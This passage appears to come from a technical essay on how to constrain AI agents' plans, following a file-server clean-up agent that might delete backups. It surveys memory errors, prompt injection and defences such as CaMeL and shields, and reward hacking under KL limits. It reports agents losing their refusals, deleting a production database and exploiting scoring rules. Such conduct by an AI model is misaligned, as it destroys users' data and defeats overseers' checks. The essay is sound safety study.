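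Deleting a bad record may not remove its influence. Many agents store short lessons from their runs, and a mistaken lesson can influence a later run and lead the agent to draw the same mistaken lesson again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. They tested three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Agents that stored whole runs succeeded on 53.5% of tasks on average, and agents that stored only lessons succeeded on 49.0%. The best design succeeded on 59.9%. It stored whole runs, chose for each task whether to write new lessons from them, and discarded any lessons afterwards. In four direct comparisons, discarding lessons beat keeping them by 3 to 28 percentage points. This is good evidence that stored lessons can do damage, but the evidence that old errors reappear in new lessons is weaker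 because it consists of statistical associations.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, collected 355 cases in which an agent with a memory failed a task that it had solved three times out of three without one. A language model acting as judge traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 70 cases the item was wrong, and in 41 it was valid but didn't apply to the task. When the researchers linked each stored lesson to the run it came from, so that the agent could check it, the failure rate on tasks the agent could normally solve fell from 6.5% to 4.5%. The agent failed 9.7% of the same tasks when rerun without a memory, so some of these failures are ordinary variation.

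### When the precedent worked and did harm

These experiments mostly measure failed tasks, but the file-server company has more to fear from a clean-up that succeeds and does harm. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested for harm directly. A coding agent worked through ordinary programming tasks for three rounds and summarised the strategies that had helped. Beforehand, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

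In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 40 histories of past actions and the feedback each had received. For example, a medical assistant that had earned good ratings by reassuring people then told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had scored well over what the user or the business needed in more than 60% of cases. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the experiment shows that models will follow a bad precedent but doesn't measure how often real logs contain one.

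Even good precedents can increase risk, because a procedure that helps an agent with ordinary requests can also help it carry out harmful ones. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents harmless written procedures and tested them on both kinds of request. Accuracy on the ordinary requests rose by 10.3 percentage points. The rate of unsafe actions on the harmful requests also rose by 10.3 points, and by 12.7 points when experts had curated the procedures.

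An agent that reuses past plans can also repeat a rare harmful one many times. Suppose the file-server agent compares three random draws on each of 1,000 tasks, and every task concerns a different server with its own backups. It will carry out the harmful plan 0.3 times on average. If it also records the space freed by each clean-up and always reuses the plan that freed the most, then once it has deleted one server's backups, it will do the same on every later server. The average rises to about 136. That is a worst case, because somebody would probably notice before the hundredth server. But they wouldn't learn of the problem from the log, where every entry will show six terabytes freed within minutes and no errors. Arbital gives a related example in which a poisoned burrito and a good one can look identical in a photograph, so the concept has to cover the burrito itself and not its image.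 For the company, that means trying to restore files from backup after a sample of clean-ups and recording the result next to the space freed.

### Changed servers, new combinations and new tasks

A precedent can also go out of date. If a change makes an old plan fail, its success rate will fall, and an agent can be built to respond. In *Integrating Learning into a BDI Agent for Environments with Changing Dynamics*, Singh, Sardina and colleagues give their agent a measure of confidence that adjusts how far it relies on what it has learned. But the success rate won't fall if the plan still runs as before and now does harm. For example, a folder that the agent has emptied every month may now hold the payroll files. The agent can still empty it, so the plan is recorded as a success, and the payroll department is the first to notice the problem. Xiong and colleagues found that their agents coped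 fairly well when the mix of tasks shifted, but they didn't test cases where the same action had become harmful. A partial remedy is to compare the current state with the state recorded in the precedent, including who owns the files and when they last changed, and to flag any difference.

Familiar steps can be harmful in a new order. Suppose a log shows that administrators often move backups into a scratch folder while they replace a disk, and that a nightly script often empties that folder. A plan that moves the backups and then runs the script will destroy the backups. Many combinations of familiar steps will be missing from the log. If it covers 200 clean-ups with six steps each, it contains at most 1,000 different pairs of consecutive steps, while 50 commands can form 2,500 pairs, so at least 1,500 have never occurred. A check of each step on its own will approve them all. Stern and Juba's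 method will reject the plan if the log records where the backups are. The scratch folder contained no backups whenever the script ran, so the method makes that a precondition of running the script. If the log doesn't record the backups' location, the method will also approve the plan.

Some tasks have no precedent. A strict planner reports that it found no plan, which is inconvenient but easy to see. A language-model agent is more likely to adapt the nearest record even if it fits poorly. Low similarity between the task and the retrieved record is a sign of this, so the agent can log the similarity and a reviewer can set a minimum. An agent can also openly plan without precedent. *Real-Time BDI Agents* (2022) describes an agent that calls a planning program when it lacks a plan for part of its goal, and can add the new plan to its library. The library then contains plans that no person wrote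 or checked, and after one successful run they look the same as the others unless each entry includes its source.

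## Restricting candidates to a set judged safe in advance

A designer can restrict an agent to plans that a person or a calculation has found safe in advance, whether or not anyone has ever used them. This is stricter than using a library of past plans, which includes plans because they have worked before. Given Shah's objection, the designer must also explain what the safe set is and why the agent's plans will stay inside it.

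### Lists of permitted actions

The simplest safe set is a whitelist. If P is a list of approved plans, the agent may consider a plan *p* only if

p ∈ P.

People have read every entry, and ordinary software blocks anything else, so both explanations are easy. Turner accepted this case. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for language models, the action-selector pattern, in which the model translates a request into one of several predefined commands and never sees what the commands return. One example is an assistant that finds and sorts files on someone's computer. The assistant never reads the files, so malicious text in them can't affect it. But most of the work then falls to the people who write the commands, and the assistant loses most of its ability to search for files by a loose description.

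Approving whole plans is laborious, so a designer may approve single actions instead. If A is the list of approved actions, a plan passes when

aᵢ ∈ A for every step *i*.

Fifty approved commands can be combined into about 16 billion six-step plans (50⁶), too many for anyone to check. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant limited to "find" and "mv", which search for files and move them, could still collect sensitive files and put them on a public network drive, even though each command is harmless for most purposes. A partial fix is to approve commands together with their arguments, so that the file-server agent may move files only between two named disks. A more general fix is to judge the situation an action leads to instead of the action itself.

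### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, do this with a *shield*, a program that removes unsafe actions from an agent's options at every step. The designer supplies a rule and a simplified model of how the world can respond. Software then treats the problem as a game against the world and computes W, the set of situations from which the agent can keep the rule forever, whatever the world does within the model. In situation *g*, after observation *l*, an action *a* passes if

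next(g, l, a) ∈ W.

Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, up to two litres a second flow in and there may be no outflow. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, so opening it could add six litres before it can be closed. The shield therefore forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres.

The same lookahead also prevents harmful combinations of actions. Suppose the rule is that backups must exist, and the model includes a script that may empty the scratch folder at any time. Moving the only backups into that folder would then lead outside W, so the shield blocks the move, although moving files is normally fine.

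This test is too strict when some risk is unavoidable. If a disk can fail at any moment, no action guarantees that every file survives, and W is empty. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare probabilities. Let val(a) be the chance of ever breaking the rule after action *a*, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible from then on, and let optval be the lowest such chance among the available actions. An action passes if

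δ · val(a) ≤ optval,

where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 they all do. At δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the risk of the safest one.

Suppose the rule for the file server is that no file may be lost for good. The chances in the table are invented.

| Next action | Chance of losing a file, ordinary night | Chance of losing a file, after a disk failure |
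|---|---|---|
| Wait for an administrator | 0.010% | 10% |
| Compress old logs | 0.015% | 12% |
| Delete temporary files | 0.030% | 15% |
| Delete the only backups | 5% | 100% |

With δ = 0.5, the limit on an ordinary night is 0.020%, so the agent may wait or compress logs but may not delete temporary files. After a disk failure the limit rises to 20%, so the agent may delete temporary files, which then carries a 15% risk. A fixed limit of 1% would instead allow the first three actions on an ordinary night and none after the failure. *ProbGuard* (2025) applies a fixed limit to language-model agents. It learns from recorded runs how likely one situation is to follow another, and intervenes when the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold.

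The relative test can also let risk build up over many steps, because the shield compares each action with the safest one available at that moment, not the safest one at the start. If each of ten steps doubles the remaining risk, all ten can pass at δ = 0.5 while the risk grows from 0.01% to about 10%. A designer who wants to limit the total risk has to track it across steps.

An older method puts the limit on the whole plan. Goldman and Boddy (1994), in *Epsilon-Safe Planning*, accept a plan if

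P(the plan reaches its goal) ≥ 1 − ε,

for an ε that the user chooses. Like Stern and Juba's guarantee, this test concerns success and not harm, so the administrators would have to make the survival of the backups part of the goal.

Goldman and Boddy also show that the probability can be wrong, because their simpler method multiplies the chances of separate events as if they were independent. In their example, a skier can drive to either of two resorts. There is a 10% chance of a blizzard, and each road is open 99.9% of the time without one but only 10% of the time during one. If the roads are treated as independent, both are closed 0.8% of the time, so a plan to try one and then the other passes at ε = 5%. But a blizzard tends to close both roads, so both are actually closed 8.1% of the time and the plan should fail the test. The same problem arises with two backup copies kept in the same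 building. Goldman and Boddy's more elaborate method builds a model of such dependencies alongside the plan, but someone has to know about the dependencies first.

Any of these tests can pass a harmful plan if its model of consequences is wrong. Jansen and colleagues state that the validity of their results depends only on the quality of the model. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof has a similar condition. If something happens that the model ruled out, their calculation counts it as a win for the agent, and the shield's safety guarantee no longer holds from then on. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment, and a shield built on the same guess would have allowed the command.

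The usual solution is to make the model pessimistic, so that it includes everything the world might do and doesn't have to predict what the world will do. A pessimistic model blocks more actions. Models are also much easier to get in a simulator. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates one automatically from small grid worlds, where an agent has to avoid lava or a pursuer, and computes the shield once before training starts. Nobody can automatically generate a model of a company's servers, scripts and employees in the same way.

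### A set that grows with evidence

When no trustworthy model exists, the agent can start with a few options known to be safe and extend the set as it learns. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, call their algorithm for this SafeOpt. It looks for the option with the highest value of an unknown function *f*, and tries to avoid ever choosing one whose value is below a threshold *h*. It assumes that similar options have similar values, so that *f* changes by at most L for each unit of distance *d*. After each trial it computes a range that probably contains the true value of each option. If ℓ(x) is the bottom of that range for an option *x* already in the set, a new option x′ joins when

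ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Suppose the file-server agent compresses logs every night and must choose how many compression jobs to run at once. Administrators rate each night from 0 to 100, and a rating below 50 means the servers became too slow. They know that four jobs are safe, and they believe that one more or one fewer changes the rating by at most five points. After a few nights, the agent is confident that four jobs rate at least 62. Six jobs would then rate at least 62 − 5 × 2 = 52, so six joins the safe set, but seven could rate as low as 47 and stays out. If several nights at six jobs raise the lower bound there to 70, every setting up to ten joins the set. If ten jobs turn out to rate only 52, the set can't grow past ten. Thirty jobs might rate very highly, but the agent won't try that setting unless a chain of safe settings leads there.

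Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every option SafeOpt tries is safe, where δ is now the allowed chance of failure. They tested it on recorded film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold. For one user, SafeOpt started from *Return of the Jedi* and its first four recommendations all scored above the threshold, whereas an unrestricted algorithm's fourth choice scored below it. They also used records of spinal stimulation in injured rats, where a bad setting can be painful. SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe choices on either dataset. Both tests used existing data, so SafeOpt's choices did not affect any patients.

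The proof relies heavily on L. If one extra job can lower the rating by 20 points instead of five, the step from six jobs to ten could make the servers unusable. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) criticises earlier methods for adding this crucial setting, and presents a method that uses the statistical model directly to determine what is safe. Sui and colleagues had already noted that their algorithm can do this too. But the statistical model has its own assumptions about how smoothly values change.

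SafeOpt also assumes that a trial leaves the world as it was. This is roughly true of changing the number of compression jobs, which the agent can reverse the next night, but not of deleting files. There is also no obvious way to measure the distance between deleting temporary files and deleting backups, because the two commands may differ by one folder name but have enormously different consequences. SafeOpt is therefore much better suited to adjusting settings than to choosing a plan in the main example.

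### Fixing a language model's plan before it reads any data

Unlike a tank controller, a language-model agent reads files, emails and web pages, and text in them can change what it does. An attack that exploits this is called a *prompt injection*. For example, a document on the company's server might contain an instruction to delete the archive folder, and an agent that reads the document while looking for old files might obey.

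Several recent designs fix the plan before the agent reads anything of that kind. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' plan-then-execute pattern, the model sees only the user's request and writes a list of commands, which the agent then carries out. Data can't add a command to the list. In their code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a short program instead. They cite CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, as an example. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL's plans are programs in a restricted form of the language Python. CaMeL labels each piece of data with its origin, and before each command runs it checks whether policy allows data of that origin to be used in that way. A command *c* with data *v* therefore runs only if

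c is in the program and allowed(c, origin(v)).

The safe set here contains the plans that follow from a trusted request, and ordinary software keeps the agent inside it. But "safe" means only that outsiders didn't choose the commands. If an administrator asks for two terabytes of space and, in one draw out of 10,000, the model's first idea is to delete the backups, these designs won't block that plan unless the policy also protects backups. The plan came from a trusted request, and untrusted data had no part in it.

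Outsiders can still influence what the fixed commands act on. If the plan is to delete every file labelled "temporary", a department can destroy a rival's files by mislabelling them. One improvement is to give each file to a separate model that has no tools and can answer only yes or no. A malicious file can then affect only its own treatment, but somebody who mislabels every file can still get them all deleted. Checking the origin of data helps more, if the policy accepts only labels applied by the file's owner or an administrator.

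These designs vary widely in how much usefulness they sacrifice. *SPA* (2026) tested an agent that plans first on AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks with attacks hidden in the data. Without rules on how data may flow, the agent completed 53.0% of tasks, and four attacks succeeded, all in the banking tasks. With the rules, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0% of tasks. About 53% of attempts ended in a rejection, typically because the plan used untrusted output from one tool as input to a more sensitive one, as when a file-server agent searches for large files and then deletes what it finds.

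Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to restrict in advance because they normally look at each screen before deciding what to do next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has a model write the whole plan in advance, with branches for the screens it expects, and retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can't add instructions but may still influence which branch the agent follows. *Secure-CUA* (2026) commits to a small program at each step instead of one long plan. Across 400 web tasks, repeated with three models and five random seeds, it completed 53.55%, compared with 55.12% for an undefended agent and 13.17% for an agent built like CaMeL. The test involved no attackers, so it shows how much the design reduces task completion but not how well it protects the agent. The small drop from the undefended agent suggests that much of the loss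 in earlier designs came from planning too far ahead.

### Choosing the plan with a solver

Fixing a plan early doesn't make it a good one. Jeong, Kim and Lee (2026), in *TAPE*, address this for tasks where one mistake can make success impossible. A language model writes several plans, and the system merges matching situations into a graph, so that the first half of one plan can join the second half of another. The model predicts the cost of each step. An *external solver*, a conventional program for optimization problems, then picks the best path whose predicted costs stay within the budget B:

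Σ ĉ(e) ≤ B, summed over the steps *e* on the path.

The system then uses *constrained decoding* to restrict the model's output to the next command on the path. If the result differs from the prediction, the system builds a new graph and plans again.

Jeong and colleagues compared TAPE with ReAct, which plans one step at a time, and Plan-and-Act, which writes a full plan but doesn't force the model to follow it. In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can get a box permanently stuck against a wall. The results are for the small model GPT-4.1 mini.

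| | Planned moves that ruled out success | Moves that departed from the plan | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.7% | 8.3% | 5% |
| Plan-and-Act | 47.7% | 4.7% | 17% |
| TAPE | 36.7% | 0% | 46% |

With constrained output, the agent never departed from its plan, but more than a third of the planned moves were still bad, and the agent carried them out. The solver's answer is correct for the graph it receives, but that graph comes from the language model. Four plans worked better than two or eight, and Jeong and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't keep a larger graph consistent. The same system solved 98% of puzzles with GPT-5 nano, so performance depends heavily on the model that supplies the predictions. These tests show that a solver helps an agent stay within a stated budget, such as a limit on hours of slow service for the file server, but none of them involved an attacker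 or a hidden harm.

### Harms that no rule mentions

Even a perfect model and perfect enforcement protect only what the rule covers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that enforcing a policy doesn't establish that it captures what people intended, and calls checking this an open research problem. Shields are particularly vulnerable to omissions in the rule, because Alshiekh and colleagues designed theirs to interfere as little as possible, forbidding an action only if it could lead to a breach of the stated rule. If the rule for the file server covers employees' documents and never mentions backups, a correctly working shield will permit deleting the backups.

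Like Arbital's narrow burrito rule, a whitelist excludes dangers that nobody thought of. This is a strong reason to prefer a whitelist for irreversible actions, even a tedious one. An approved script can still have effects that its reviewers missed, and a strict list also excludes good ideas that nobody thought of. For example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer-service chatbot that accepts only requests resembling those on a list. It would turn away a customer whose reasonable question the developers hadn't anticipated.

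### When no plan passes

A strict enough safety test can rule out every plan for a task. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) notes that standard benchmarks include tasks that nobody can complete with safety guarantees, because they require decisions based on untrusted content that the agent can't verify. For instance, if a user asks the agent to find a software project in an online discussion and download it, the agent has to trust the discussion to some extent.

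The methods differ in whether they always leave the agent an action. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always leaves at least one, provided the agent starts inside W and the world behaves as modelled. Jansen and colleagues' test always allows the safest available action, even if that action is dangerous. In the file-server example, after a disk failure, it would allow an action with a 10% chance of losing a file, because every alternative is worse. A fixed limit of 1% would rule out every action, including waiting. That may be more useful if it makes the agent call an administrator at once, but the designer has to arrange the call, or the disks will fill up while the agent does nothing.

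Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, so an agent shouldn't ask for approval too often. Better planning can reduce the number of requests. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a basic agent placed a load of 48.2 on its human overseers, compared with 32.4 for an agent that tracked where its data came from, and both completed the same share of AgentDojo's tasks. The paper's own agent, Prudentia, goes further by planning in advance to avoid violations, while other agents propose a forbidden action and wait for it to be refused. This helps if the rules describe the harm well, but if they don't, an agent that is good at planning around rules will also be good at finding harmful actions they fail to forbid.

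### The most extreme plan the rule still allows

A safe set does not determine which of its members the agent chooses. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' designs, the agent ranks its actions and the shield carries out the first one that passes. Suppose the company adds a rule that the agent must never delete the only copy of a backup. The shield blocks the plan that scored 96, but the next plan might copy the backups to a single worn-out disk, delete the originals and score 95. That plan obeys the rule but leaves the company hardly better off. The evaluator's score still doesn't include the safety of the backups, so the highest-scoring plan that passes will tend to protect them as little as the rule allows.

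A limit on probability has the same weakness. Suppose each clean-up may have at most a 0.01% chance of losing data. If the riskiest permitted plans score highest, the agent will choose plans close to that limit every time, and the chance of at least one loss over 1,000 clean-ups will be about 9.5%. Goldman and Boddy mention that engineers of risky systems usually set a failure limit for a whole period of use. To keep the total chance of a loss at 1% over 1,000 clean-ups, the company would need a limit of about 0.001% for each.

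The designer can also add a margin, such as requiring two tested copies of every backup when one would be enough. The margin has to cover errors in the model as well as known risks, and nobody knows exactly how large those errors are. A short whitelist of harmless plans needs no margin, but with 16 billion permitted combinations, the company has to assume that a wide search will find the worst plan that passes the test and scores well.

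## Drawing candidates from a learned model

A whitelist or a log of past clean-ups contains few new plans, but a model trained on those clean-ups can write new ones in the same style. The file-server agent could draw three plans from such a model and carry out the one with the highest proxy score. Nobody has read these plans in advance, so the safety claim depends on the *base distribution*, which is how likely the model is to produce each plan before any scoring. Administrators don't delete a company's only backups, so a model that imitates them closely should hardly ever produce a plan that does.

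### Learning from records alone

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results. Usually the system tries actions and learns from the results. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) studies systems that can't try actions and have only a fixed set of records to learn from.

The standard method learns a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. For each recorded step from *s* to *s′* with reward *r*, training moves the estimate towards

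r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where γ is a number slightly below one that discounts later rewards, and the maximum runs over every possible next action *a′*. The records cover only some of those actions. For the others Q is a guess, and the maximum tends to pick the most inflated guess. This is the optimizer's curse inside the training process, and the inflated number then spreads to the estimates for earlier situations. A system that could try the overrated action would discover the mistake. One that learns from fixed records never does.

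Fujimoto and colleagues call this problem *extrapolation error*. In one test, a controller for a simulated robot learned by trial and error, while a second controller of the same design learned from the same data without choosing any of the actions. The second did much worse in every trial. When a controller trained the second way was given a million recorded steps from an expert, it soon began taking actions the expert didn't take and failed to learn the task.

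The file-server evaluator could go wrong in the same way if the company trained it on past clean-ups. It could give deleting the backups a score of 96, and no clean-up in the log would show that the score was wrong.

*Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ), Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions. In each situation, the agent draws *n* actions from this model, a second network adjusts each by at most Φ, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q. Training computes the maximum over candidates restricted in the same way, so guesses about unfamiliar actions are much less likely to affect the estimates. The agent imitates the recorded actions when *n* = 1 and Φ = 0, and approaches an ordinary search over all actions as both numbers grow.

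A proof covers the simple case where there are finitely many situations and an action always has the same result in the same situation. In that case, an agent that takes only recorded actions in recorded situations has no extrapolation error, and batch-constrained learning does at least as well as the recorded behaviour. Like Stern and Juba's guarantee, this one doesn't rule out harm, because it covers only reward.

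In the robot tests, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the recorded behaviour every time. For one set of records, the researchers made an expert act randomly 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ performed far better than that expert. Plain imitation beat BCQ only when the records came from an expert without this interference. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) adapted BCQ to Atari video games, where it outperformed the earlier methods in the comparison.

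### When a few draws beat many

In *EMaQ*, Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020) removed the network that adjusts actions, so that every candidate comes directly from the model of recorded behaviour. Their agent draws N actions and takes the one with the highest estimated value. With N = 1 it reproduces the recorded behaviour. As N grows, it approaches the best behaviour that uses only actions the model can produce. They prove that a larger N never makes the agent worse when the value estimates are exact.

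When the agent chose between actions using learned estimates of their value, drawing more candidates sometimes made results worse. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, varying the number of actions drawn at each step, N, from 5 to 400. Five draws were enough to improve clearly on the recorded behaviour in almost every setting. In one setting, the records came from a controller that acted at random and earned a total reward of about zero. Drawing five random actions at each step and taking the one with the highest estimated value raised the reward to about 2,000. But when the records mixed the work of a half-trained controller and a fully trained one, results tended to fall as N rose, probably because a larger N makes the agent more likely to draw an action outside the recorded behaviour whose estimated value is badly wrong.

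This is some of the most direct evidence that a small candidate set can protect an agent from its evaluator's errors, but it doesn't establish a safe number. Eight draws worked best on two simulated kitchen tasks, 50 and 100 worked best on two small mazes, and no number of draws solved the larger mazes. The agent also draws candidates at every step, so a 20-step clean-up with five draws per step involves 100 draws. If one drawn action in 10,000 were harmful and overrated, the agent would take such an action in about 1% of clean-ups.

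Ghasemipour and colleagues also compared two kinds of generative model trained on the same records. The two models performed almost identically when they acted alone. When the agent chose among several draws, one model gave much worse results, and extra draws did not steadily improve them. Two plan generators for the file server could likewise look equally competent in a sample of 100 plans but differ greatly in how often they propose deleting the backups.

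All this work dates from 2020 or earlier and concerns games and simulated robots. Developers of language models have since applied a related principle: they train a model to predict human text, then train it further by reinforcement learning while limiting how far it may drift from the original model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes all leading language models as products of this method and argues that it may not work as intended.

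### What an imitator can't rule out

The usual measure of drift is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the base model produces plan *p* with probability β(p) and the trained agent with probability π(p), the divergence is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(p) · ln(π(p) / β(p)).

The divergence is measured in nats. A plan that the base model never produces would make it infinite, so any finite budget excludes that plan. A finite budget can still permit a rare plan. If the base model proposes deleting the backups once in 10,000 draws and the agent always does it, the divergence is ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, which is within a budget of 10 nats.

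A base model can imitate people very closely and still leave this gap. Suppose administrators never delete the only backups, but their imitator does so once in 10,000 draws. The usual measure of imitation, KL(people‖imitator), is then only about 0.0001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but the agent's divergence from the administrators, KL(agent‖people), is infinite. Keeping the agent close to the imitator therefore doesn't keep it close to the people.

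Better training might seem likely to drive that rate to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that for an ideal imitator it need not. Their imitator is Bayesian: it weighs every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves, gives shorter programs more weight at the start, and updates on what it observes. Let E be some event that has never happened, and U the agent's scoring rule. Once E happens, there is a policy that scores as close to the maximum as one likes, and its divergence from the imitator over the agent's whole remaining life, in bits, is less than

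d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ).

Here K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, d is a small constant, v is the score the policy has to beat, and ξ is the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far. So if the event and the scoring rule are simple, a fairly small budget is enough for the policy to get near-maximal scores.

The proof pairs each hypothesis with a twin. If one hypothesis is that the administrators always compress logs first, its twin might be that they do so until the company hires its thousandth employee, and from then on do whatever scores highest. The twin's program is Δ bits longer. Both hypotheses fit everything the imitator has seen equally well, so the twin keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight, and the imitator must give at least that much probability to a sudden switch. An agent can therefore make the switch for a one-time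 penalty of at most Δ bits, and then maximise its score freely.

The length of the training record doesn't appear in the bound. As the record grows, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, but extraordinarily slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Switching from KL divergence to *total variation distance*, another common measure of how far two distributions differ, does not solve the problem. The paper shows that with a limit on this distance, the agent raises the probability only of actions that maximise its score, even when the base model is a perfect copy of the trusted people.

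The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and a real language model may distribute its small probabilities quite differently. The proof shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the budget, but not that a trained agent would find it. That policy is harmful only if the highest-scoring behaviour is harmful, as it is in the file-server example.

### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and was also the base model for the teacher. For each student reply, the teacher earned a reward between 0 and 1, based on a separate program's rating of how positive the reply's mood was. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (pieces of text), with the total divergence capped at either 10 or 20 nats.

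When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and each of its empty replies counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After a few silent exchanges, the base model assigned high probability to more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the untrained teacher better than the 10-nat teacher about 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher about 89% of the time.

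With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the base model overestimated how often people behave this way, and the agent exploited the error. They also found that longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as high a proportion of empty replies. A small average divergence per token is therefore not very reassuring, because one early switch in behavior can determine everything that follows.

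A silent teacher is rude but not dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment used one base model and one odd reward. It supports a narrower claim, that reinforcement learning can easily turn a rare, simple habit of an imitator into its normal behaviour. The same could happen with a harmful habit, such as deleting a folder, because that is also simple.

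### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base model, which Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda had described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps the most plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the model asks a person for help. The table shows three invented hypotheses about the administrators, all equally plausible.

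| Next action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | 60% | 50% | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| Compress old logs | 40% | 49% | 43% | 44% | 40% |
| Delete the only backups | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Ask an administrator | – | – | – | – | 10% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the average, so an agent with a budget of 4.6 nats could always delete the backups. The cautious imitator gives that action no probability, so no finite budget allows it. If the true account of the administrators is among the hypotheses, staying close to the cautious imitator constrains the agent at least as much as staying close to the administrators would. The chance of asking for help also shrinks with experience, in the sense that the sum of its cubes over all time is finite.

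Nobody knows how to build this method efficiently. Several separately trained models could stand in for the hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all be wrong in the same places. The method also limits how far the agent can outperform the people it learned from, and it requires somebody to answer the agent's questions.

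### Updating the generator on what worked

A designer may base an imitator's probabilities on a model of what people do, then find that the resulting plans are mediocre. The obvious improvement is to update the model on which plans worked, but this brings back the selection that imitation was meant to avoid.

Suppose the company draws many plans from its generator, keeps the top tenth by proxy score, trains the next generator to imitate those, and repeats. If the plans that delete the backups always reach the top tenth, their share rises tenfold each round, from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1% and 10%. After the fourth round, the generator produces only plans that delete the backups. Keeping the top half instead of the top tenth only delays this, since the share then doubles each round and reaches 82% after 13 rounds.

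The designer can stop after one or two rounds, or limit how far each new generator drifts from the original. Either way, the designer can favor safer plans over better-scoring ones, but still won't know which setting is safe enough. Updating only on plans the agent has actually carried out is slower, which could help if people inspect the results between rounds. The delay helps less with irreversible actions, because the company has already lost one set of backups by the time the first deletion enters the training data.

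### Whether reinforcement learning narrows the proposals

Reinforcement learning does this kind of updating on a large scale. Researchers disagree about whether it mainly makes a language model more likely to produce solutions it could already find or also teaches it new ones. The usual test, *pass@k*, gives a model *k* attempts at each problem and counts the problems it solves at least once.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points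 at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning for 25 hard problems it had solved, they found that at least one attempt contained sound reasoning for 24 of them.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tracked individual questions with up to 16,384 attempts each. After prolonged reinforcement learning, one model failed to solve 175 questions that its base model could solve, and solved 48 that the base model could not. Some trained models also became less predictable from word to word while their final answers became more alike. Three plans that a reviewer reads for the file server may therefore differ only in wording.

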